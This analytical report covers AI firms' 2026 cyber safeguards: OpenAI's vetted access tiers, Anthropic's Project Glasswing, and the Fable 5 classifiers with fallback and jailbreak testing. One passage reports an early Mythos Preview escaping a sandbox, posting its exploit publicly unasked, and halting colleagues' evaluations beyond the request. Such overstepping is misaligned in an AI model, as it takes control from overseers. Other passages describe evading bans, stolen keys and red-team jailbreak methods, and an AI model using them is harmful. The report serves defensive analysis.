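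The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have a commercial interest in appearing vigilant and in selling AI for defence. The cases should not be dismissed for that reason, since several embarrass the company that reported them. Anthropic warns that its September examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable activity it had found.

### How attackers get around bans

A banned attacker can open another account. Google has found attackers automating account registration and moving from one free trial to the next. Others buy access through resellers, which makes it harder for the AI company to know who is using its model. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox, an underground service whose sellers claimed to have their own model, actually ran on commercial ones.

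Stolen API keys are a more serious problem. An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer's software to the AI company and determines who pays. An attacker with a stolen key gets computing power at the owner's expense, and the activity appears to come from the owner. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the traffic with that of their owners. Closing such an account would cut off an innocent customer, and the attacker could switch to another key. Anthropic therefore advises its customers to protect these keys as carefully as any other credential for their live systems.

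Attackers also split their work among several companies' models, so each company may see only part of an operation. Sharing indicators helps, but AWS warns that they were of limited use in the February case. The attacker relied on open-source tools that penetration testers also use, so finding one of them on a network does not prove that an attack is under way.

No vendor has logs of a model that an attacker runs privately. OpenAI's February 2026 report gives an example from an influence campaign. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model and described operators using AI models that they ran locally. OpenAI learned about those models only because the user had put the reports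 into ChatGPT.

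## February to May 2026: the strongest models go only to vetted defenders

Between February and May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to rely more on checking who a customer was before giving them the strongest help with finding and exploiting flaws. Bans and account monitoring take effect only after an attacker has started using a model. Refusals and classifiers act sooner, but they cannot reliably tell a penetration tester from an intruder.

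### Why reading the request was not enough

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards on a coding model released that February and reports how accurate they are. A fast classifier first picks out anything related to cybersecurity. A second, slower model then decides whether the material is low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use (such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning) or a harmful action against someone else's system. On a set of difficult test prompts, the second model caught 77.8% of those in the two more serious categories, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged belonged there. For the coding model's answers, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%.

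The monitor probably does better on everyday traffic than on OpenAI's test set, which included borderline cases and jailbreaks that had gotten past an earlier version. But much of the work in the high-risk dual-use category is legitimate, so even a correct flag there is only weak evidence that the user is an attacker.

Skilled people could also get past the monitor. OpenAI's red teamers found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, and the UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours, though it needed repeated attempts to work. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it expected its other monitoring to catch people who used such a jailbreak.

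A company that knows which of its customers are professionals can relax the filter for them and keep it strict for everyone else.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for matching safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

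Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High. But according to the system card, OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model qualified. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests, which cover hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. It completed 12 of the 15 simulated network scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. However, it failed a scenario in which it had to evade detection software, and it solved nothing in a separate multi-stage test run by the security company Irregular.

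The programme began as an exception for people whose work kept triggering the safeguards. Anyone who logged in could use the model's cyber abilities by default, under monitoring. If monitoring flagged a request as too risky, the system could send it to the less capable GPT-5.2. Users who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep using the stronger model. Individuals did this by submitting a photo of a government identity document, which the company Persona processed, according to Willison's blog post *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Businesses could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invite-only scheme.

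OpenAI originally wanted very few users to need the programme. According to *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI help page for developers, the company planned to replace most account checks with checks on individual requests. But ten weeks after the launch, it was expanding the programme to thousands of people.

Verified users could get help with penetration testing, red team exercises, malware analysis and similar work. OpenAI still prohibited them from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests. An identity document does not prove that a target's owner has agreed to a test, so the company continued to rely on its terms of use and monitoring to prevent unauthorised tests. Users who frequently asked for harmful actions could lose their access.

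OpenAI also committed $10 million in model-usage credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the first four recipients. Socket and Semgrep work on the security of the outside components that developers build into their software, while Calif and Trail of Bits employ vulnerability researchers.

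### Models trained to refuse less

On 14 April OpenAI added further tiers and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), this variant of GPT-5.4 was trained to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Only customers in the highest tiers could use it, starting with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI warned that it might restrict access where it could not see what people were doing, for example if a contract barred OpenAI from keeping a customer's data or if the customer used the model through another company's platform.

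Two days later it named 17 participants in the wider programme, eight of them banks or investment companies. It also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute so they could test the model's abilities and safeguards.

Willison found the April announcement difficult to follow. The arrangement was clearer by 7 May, when OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels:

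| Access | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | General use and software development |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Fewer refusals for verified defensive work | Code review, malware analysis, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Fewest refusals, with stronger identity checks and account controls | Authorised penetration tests and red team exercises |

OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The main difference was that it refused fewer requests. This limits what vetting can achieve, because someone who jailbreaks the public model gets roughly the same abilities without an identity check.

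At the middle level, the safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment, attempts to stay hidden in a network and attacks on third parties. From 1 June, individuals who used the most permissive models also had to turn on phishing-resistant login. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems already resisted phishing.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic went further and kept an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. It had been using the model internally since 24 February, and on 7 April it announced that only selected organisations would receive access, through Project Glasswing. In the system card, Anthropic explains that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and that attackers would benefit if everyone had it. The company's policy on catastrophic risks did not require it to withhold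 the model.

Examples in Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), include a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the line of code containing the FFmpeg flaw five million times.

Mythos was clearly much better at writing exploits than Anthropic's previous best model. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier and David Lie (2026), mentions the widely repeated figure that Mythos turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks, while the earlier model managed two. These were not 181 separate ways into an ordinary user's browser. When Anthropic made the exercise into a standard test, it left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, and almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws.

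Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

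Partners could use Mythos Preview only for defensive security work. Anthropic monitored three kinds of use: plainly prohibited work, such as developing computer worms; high-risk dual use, such as exploit development; and ordinary dual use, such as looking for vulnerabilities. It blocked none of them, because the partners needed to do some of this work. Anthropic therefore relied mostly on vetting to prevent misuse, rather than on the refusals and classifiers used for a public model.

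On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet its security requirements before getting access, but the announcement does not list those requirements. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a broader programme with three tiers of access.

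### What the partners found and fixed

Anthropic reported its first results on 22 May in an update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

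Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Its security team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes running the model on more than 50 of the company's code repositories.

Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

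| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of these, patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked findings were real, which is a good record for an automated tool. The model was less reliable on severity, since people agreed with its rating of high or critical in only 62% of cases. The 530 reported flaws include some that Anthropic sent to maintainers without checking, because the maintainers had asked for them directly.

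The last two rows are more worrying, because maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Many of the reports were recent, and the usual deadline for publication is 90 days, so the share was likely to rise. Anthropic may also have missed some patches that maintainers released quietly. But several maintainers said they lacked the staff to keep up, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly. They were already receiving many poor AI-generated bug reports.

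Businesses patched their own code faster than open-source projects did. In the first three weeks of Claude Security's public beta, its users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the extra steps in open-source work, where someone must write a careful report and a volunteer must then find time to act on it.

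### The case for a head start

Anthropic's main argument for Glasswing is that other companies will soon build similar models and may release them without adequate safeguards. If defenders get the first such model early, they can repair important software before attackers have the same kind of tool. A few dozen partners can protect many people because billions use the software they maintain.

The plan works only if the head start lasts long enough. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. AISI, the British institute that tested Mythos Preview, also thought more such models were likely. Some of the advantage may never have existed. Schneier points out that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. Anthropic accepts that public models can find many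 flaws but considers them worse at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. In June, only two months after Glasswing began, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public Mythos-class model with safety classifiers.

Defenders also have to search the software that attackers will search. Schneier expects Mythos to do best on widely used open-source projects, browsers and similar code, because its training data included so much of it. It is likely to do worse on medical devices, industrial control systems and the specialised software of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of these fields well could make up for the model's weakness there, while a general software company in Glasswing might never look at such systems.

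Attackers can exploit a flaw until users install the patch. In the BeyondTrust case, they did so within days of the public advisory. If Glasswing produces thousands of patches and users install them slowly, attackers will have more known flaws to choose from for a while. Anthropic acknowledges this risk and advises developers to release fixes faster and make updates easier to install. It also planned to gradually shift its own support from finding flaws to getting them fixed.

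In early results, the head start looks most useful for companies like Mozilla, which have their own security staff and can send updates straight to users. It looks much less useful for volunteer projects, which would probably benefit more from money and people to write patches than from another list of flaws.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Schneier and Lie accept that Anthropic seems to be acting responsibly, but they object that a private company is deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooks the software in a hospital or a power grid, the people harmed will have had no say in the decision.

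Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. A security vendor with access may be able to build products that its competitors can't match. Selective access also lets the AI companies earn money from models they describe as too dangerous for general release. Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But OpenAI was restricting a model of its own by then.

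OpenAI tries to solve the gatekeeper problem by using objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automating them over time. The company argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay on the project's governance, interprets this as a criticism of Anthropic's hand-picked list. OpenAI's approach does differ from Anthropic's at the lower tiers, where an individual defender can apply with an identity document. The difference is small at the top tier, because OpenAI also chose who could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, starting with vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

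Anthropic argued that someone had to choose who got access because nobody yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over projects like Glasswing. The governance essay proposes a similar body with its own board and funding, because a project without OpenAI looks like a club led by Anthropic.

Schneier and Lie also want independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures and funded access for academic researchers. In April, outsiders had little evidence beyond 198 cases in which contractors had reviewed the model's severity ratings. The May update partly addressed this by reporting how many of the checked findings were wrong. American and British government testers also have access, which helps, but their job is to evaluate models, and the companies still choose the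 customers.

### Those who have to wait

All 11 outside launch partners were based in the United States, and most were very large companies. The June expansion brought in more countries and industries, but the project still had only about 200 members. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

Small organisations without access to the models still benefit when large vendors and open-source projects repair the browsers and operating systems they run. This helps much less with a hospital's old equipment or a water company's custom control software, which no Glasswing partner may ever examine. Schneier and Lie would therefore give controlled access to academics and to specialists in such systems, even if this meant vetting more people.

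OpenAI's programme is easier for small teams to enter than Anthropic's, and both companies offer scanning products based on less restricted models. OpenAI said in April that Codex Security had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities since its recent launch, and that free scanning had reached over 1,000 open-source projects. These tools reduce the disadvantage of waiting for the restricted models, but they don't remove it if those models are as much better as Anthropic says.

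### Leaked access and careless use

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people outside Anthropic's vetted list had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. They belonged to a private online forum, and one member reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to The Next Web, Anthropic was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the access extended any further.

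The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks, which may explain why monitoring for misuse did not stop them. But Anthropic had chosen not to block dangerous requests on this model, so an intruder with worse intentions would have faced few restrictions.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of employees at the approved companies probably had access, and each new member added more. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but offered no evidence beyond the leak. His point about access is a problem for both companies, because the obvious way to answer complaints about waiting is to admit more people, which would raise the risk of a leak.

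OpenAI had listed similar risks in February. It expected its vetting to be a significant but imperfect obstacle, and warned that identity checks could fail and banned users could return under new names. It later required phishing-resistant logins, which make approved accounts harder to steal. Approved users could still misuse their own accounts, so OpenAI keeps monitoring verified customers too.

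Even an honest customer can use the model badly. In *The waitlist is not the control*, Kale (2026) argues that a vendor's approval does not make a business ready to use cyber AI, and that businesses need their own guardrails. Anthropic's tests give some support to this view. In one, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sandbox. The model escaped, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another incident, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it stopped every similar one that colleagues were running.

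Anthropic did not see such severe behaviour in the final version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. Customers therefore have reason to limit which systems the model can reach and to have a person approve actions that could do damage. They also need to protect the results, because an attacker who obtained a list of a company's unpatched flaws would not need access to Mythos to find them.

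## June 2026: a public model released behind safety classifiers

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and as Claude Mythos 5, which went to the vetted organisations in Project Glasswing at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government.

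Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it can do. They differ in their safeguards. Safety classifiers screen Fable 5's conversations and stop it from answering some requests. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners.

In April, Anthropic had hoped to offer a model this strong to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. In the launch post for Fable 5, it judged that it now had them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. It also prioritized coverage over precision, knowing that the classifiers would block many harmless requests.

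### What the classifiers keep from the public

When a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request, Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model, so the gap between it and Mythos 5 is a rough measure of what a block costs an attacker. In the system card for the new models, Anthropic gives these success rates:

| Task | Mythos 5 without safeguards | Opus 4.8 |
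|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a general description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find a flaw that crashes up-to-date open-source software | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Turn a known Firefox crash into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The gap is modest for finding flaws but very large for exploiting them. The Firefox figure overstates the danger to ordinary users because it comes from the same kind of test used for Mythos Preview, which leaves out the browser's sandbox.

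The UK's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found them about as capable as Mythos Preview. The model completed the institute's simulated attack on a weakly defended company in six of ten attempts. It did not complete a similar simulation with some basic defences added, such as antivirus software on every machine, but it got as far as step 21 of 23.

Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which covers models that still need human help to carry out a large operation. It added the new classifiers anyway because the test results were so strong.

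### From a request to a fallback

Anthropic's system card (2026) describes a two-stage check. First, a probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic. The probe is a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If a conversation looks suspicious, the probe passes it to a second AI model that Anthropic trained to recognise harmful cyber exchanges. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

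This arrangement probably saves a lot of computing. Fable 5 produces the activations anyway, so reading them takes little extra computation, and the slower second model runs on only part of the traffic.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added new attacks from its automated testing tools. It gave extra weight in the training data to long tasks carried out by agents, because it thinks these make widespread abuse possible.

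When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's web, desktop or mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers automatically and the user sees a notice naming the model that replied. When developers connect their own software to Fable 5, the software receives a refusal with a category of reason. No other model answers by default, but developers can write code to try another model or ask Anthropic to switch models for them.

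Similar classifiers cover biology and chemistry, the development of rival AI models, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

Anthropic checked the cyber classifiers on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. The delay suggests that early steps often looked harmless on their own and that the classifiers flagged attempts as their purpose became clearer. In separate cyber tests, where flagged requests were blocked instead of triggering a fallback, Fable 5 made no progress. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those tests, so they only show that the classifiers can detect an undisguised attack.

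Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better for the user than a refusal. An answer is also more useful to an attacker, since Opus 4.8 has weaker safeguards than Fable 5 and can find many of the same flaws. Anthropic says Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, which they could already use. This is reasonable as long as Opus 4.8 is safe enough to offer to everyone. The software blogger paddo notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that every successful attack in the tests of Fable 5.1, the September version, ran on the fallback model.

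### Four categories of request

After a suspension in June had taken the model offline, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers were supposed to block. It has four categories:

| Category | Two examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water equipment | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
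| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw; analysing logs after an attack | Allow |

Prohibited requests would help attackers much more than defenders, are openly criminal, or could do very great harm. Some still have legitimate uses. For instance, defenders regularly test whether an intruder could get past their detection software, but Anthropic blocks help with this because evading detection is so common in real attacks.

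Security professionals routinely do work that counts as high-risk dual use. This work looks like an attack, and a classifier cannot check whether the user is authorised, so Fable 5 blocks such requests from professionals and intruders alike. Anthropic recommended that professionals use Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some safeguards for verified people and organisations.

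Low-risk requests are more often useful for defence, and benign ones improve security with little chance of abuse. Similar tasks can fall into different categories. Taking malware apart to see how it works counts as benign, but debugging it is prohibited, so an analyst who has to repair a broken sample before it will run could easily make a prohibited request.

The list leaves out some related activities, including game cheating, automated ticket buying and scams that involve no malware. Separate classifiers cover some of these, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful.

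### The safety margin

A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one, and a developer who makes it stricter to catch more harmful requests will normally block more harmless ones too. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but don't look clearly safe, and calls this range of requests the safety margin.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. It expected the larger margin to frustrate users, but preferred that to withholding a model that was also much better at ordinary programming, research and office work.

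The margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks. When the margin is wide, a jailbreak that moves the boundary slightly mostly unlocks answers that Anthropic already considered harmless, rather than the dangerous ones it would reach if there were no margin. A narrow jailbreak that unlocks one truly harmful behaviour is worse. Anthropic most wants to prevent universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours.

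So the number of reported jailbreaks is a poor measure of how unsafe the model is. The margin also gives Anthropic a convenient defence, because the company draws the boundary and can describe an embarrassing bypass as falling within the margin. Outsiders can assess that description only if they know what the bypass produced and whether other tools could have produced it.

### Which flaws the model may look for

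Because so much defensive work depends on finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 only from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. When many models can already find a flaw, attackers gain little from having another model that can, and a maintainer can use Fable 5 to find and fix it. A successful jailbreak could give an attacker something new only if the flaw takes a Mythos-class model to find. Anthropic separately blocks the automatic generation of exploits.

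The company cites a long-standing view among security researchers, shared by the US government, that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. That view developed when a skilled person had to find each flaw. It may hold less well when a model finds thousands of flaws and volunteers cannot patch them quickly, as happened with the open-source reports from Project Glasswing.

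The rule is sensible but hard to apply. Nobody knows for certain whether another model could find a particular flaw until somebody tries it. A classifier has to act while the work is still under way, so it can at best estimate this from how difficult the search looks. A security researcher who is blocked also has no easy way to know whether the search was too advanced or fell within the safety margin.

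The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, so a search that was prohibited in June could be allowed in September even if Fable 5 had not changed. This stops Anthropic from withholding help that attackers can easily get elsewhere, but it also lets the least cautious developer of a strong model partly determine what everyone else allows.

### Tests before the release

For most of its tests of the safeguards, Anthropic used a set of realistic attack tasks that its older models could usually complete. If Fable 5 then failed, the likely reason was its safeguards and not a lack of ability. The results were:

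| Test | Who or what attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | People, in about 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Vetted people, in 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Automated test | A version of Claude Opus 4.7 trained not to refuse | 5% of tasks completed on Fable 5 |
| Open-ended test | UK AI Security Institute | Partial success; no reliable completion of long tasks |

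A bug bounty pays people for each weakness they find. Anthropic ran this one with Gray Swan, a company that organises such competitions. The launch post reports more than 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. Nearly all the attempts behind that figure were in the public competition, where participants attacked Opus 4.8, protected by safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Only the much smaller private competition used Fable 5 itself.

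Participants also worked under restrictions that a real attacker would not face. They could not connect their own software directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists these limitations. The results are still fairly good evidence that a person typing prompts would struggle to get past the classifiers, since only two kinds of attack worked in about 100,000 attempts, and both involved simpler tasks with some legitimate use.

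The automated test covers part of what the competition left out. The attacking model had up to 400 turns per task and could go back or start again whenever Fable 5 blocked it. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 57%, both with their normal safeguards, compared with 5% for Fable 5. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic says they do not represent real attacks. The results therefore suggest that Fable 5's safeguards are much stronger than its predecessors', but they are less reliable as an estimate of how many real attacks would succeed.

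The AI Security Institute got further than the other testers of Fable 5. Within a few hours, its staff had a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. They were still working on this when the model came out.

Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute made progress in less time than that, which is a warning, but it did not achieve the complete attack that would have proved the expectation wrong. The institute cautioned against using the time it took to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. That time therefore can't be compared with the ten hours its testers needed to break OpenAI's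 monitor in February.

Several companies also tested the safeguards, mostly on the modified Opus 4.8. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an approach that had worked on an earlier version of the safeguards and got the model to exploit a Firefox flaw, but did not find a universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed. ALICE could not complete any of the tasks but found that the classifiers treated marginal dual-use requests inconsistently.

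Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single requests. The institute, by contrast, succeeded within hours. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the classifiers had learned to recognise published jailbreaks, while the institute's experts developed a new one. If so, an attacker who copies a jailbreak from a forum would have a much harder time than a skilled team with a few days to work on it.

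### The cost to honest users

Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. This figure averages over all users, including people editing letters, and all classifiers, including those for biology. Programmers and security staff would have encountered the cyber classifiers much more often than the average suggests.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate reached 100% on the ProgramBench test, so a score published under Fable 5's name would have measured Opus 4.8 instead.

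According to paddo, some users complained in July that Fable 5 had returned from its suspension less intelligent, until an outside tester showed that the model was the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The complaints had some basis, because Anthropic had added a classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The notice in Anthropic's own apps should have made the reason clear, but people who used the model through other software saw it only if the developer displayed it.

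Ordinary programming can trigger a cyber classifier because the classifier checks more than the user's own words. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the classifiers on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, examine everything the model reads, including files and search results. A programmer could therefore trigger one by opening a project that contains security code, even without asking about security.

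In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the fallback to Opus 4.8, though he found the classifiers overeager. He argues that nobody was going to give the public an unrestricted Mythos 5, so the practical alternative to getting Opus 4.8 for 5% of the time was getting it all of the time. This argument is strong for users who rarely trigger the classifiers but weak for penetration testers, because nearly all of their work would go to Opus 4.8 anyway.

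The June settings were stricter than those on Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 5. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic said it expected the new model's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the model's cyber safeguards match Fable 5's except that users may look for vulnerabilities in source code. This exception probably accounts for much of the expected drop in interventions. Penetration testing and exploit generation remained blocked.

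The same announcement compares the two models on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering. Opus 4.8 took over whenever a classifier blocked Opus 5 or Fable 5, so some of Opus 5's lead over Fable 5 may reflect fewer interruptions rather than better programming. The size of that effect depends on how often each model was blocked.

### Why a flag leads to a fallback and not a ban

An invented example shows why even an accurate classifier flags mostly honest people. Suppose a company handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

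| Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 honest | 49,995 | 949,905 |

About 50,000 honest sessions are flagged along with 99 malicious ones, so about one flag in 500 is correct. If the company closed an account after every flag, it would shut out about 500 honest customers for each attacker. A fallback instead gives those customers a somewhat weaker answer and lets them continue.

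Honest sessions are so much more common that most flags would be wrong even if the classifier improved considerably. If the company reduced the share of honest sessions it flagged from 5% to 1%, there would still be about 100 wrong flags for each correct one. For half of the flags to be correct, it could flag only about one honest session in 10,000.

The real numbers are unknown, since nobody can count the malicious sessions that a company misses. If attackers were more common, a flag would be stronger evidence of malice. Several flags on one account would also be stronger evidence than one, although a security professional could trigger them as quickly as an attacker.

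The disadvantage of a fallback is that a blocked attacker can try again. In the invented example, each malicious session has a 1% chance of escaping the classifier, so someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that blocks one version of a request will probably block similar ones, but a patient attacker also learns from each failure.

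Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can detect the attempts and respond before anyone uses one on a large scale. This requires records of what people tried.

### Thirty days of records

Along with Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. The rule covers business customers and people who use the models through another company's cloud service. Many businesses had used Claude under agreements that Anthropic would store nothing.

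The company wants the records mainly to find attacks that no single request reveals and new jailbreaks that the classifiers missed. It can also use them to identify harmless requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake. It promised not to train models on the records, to log every time an employee looks at them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases.

Keeping records for thirty days should be long enough to catch many attackers who spread their work over several sessions. A group that worked slowly enough could still avoid detection, because the records of its early steps would be gone before its later steps looked suspicious.

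Some customers did not want Anthropic to hold their data. Several of the independent testers withheld confidential test prompts from Fable 5 because of the new data retention rule, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A bank or hospital might have similar worries about customer records, and the rule could push such organisations to a model with weaker safeguards and no retention requirement for general use, such as Opus 5.

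On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system, developed with the help of more than 100 customers, that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls while still allowing checks for misuse. Anthropic argued that some kind of record was needed because attackers steal business customers' credentials, and this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour.

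The new system was due to roll out in phases starting later in the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention, which Anthropic had required in June. Anthropic presumably considered these customers unlikely to be attackers, but without the records it would have been harder to notice if one of their accounts was stolen.

The general rule still applied in November. *Fable 5.2 billiger, Claude Data kommt ungefragt* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which requires 30-day retention unless the company expressly permits otherwise.

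### What changed by Fable 5.2

Anthropic relaxed the cyber classifiers in two steps. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, was the first Fable model that let everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic says in the model's system card that the safeguards otherwise aim to block the same risky exchanges as before. The change fits the rule about what other models can find, because Opus 5 was already public and was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws.

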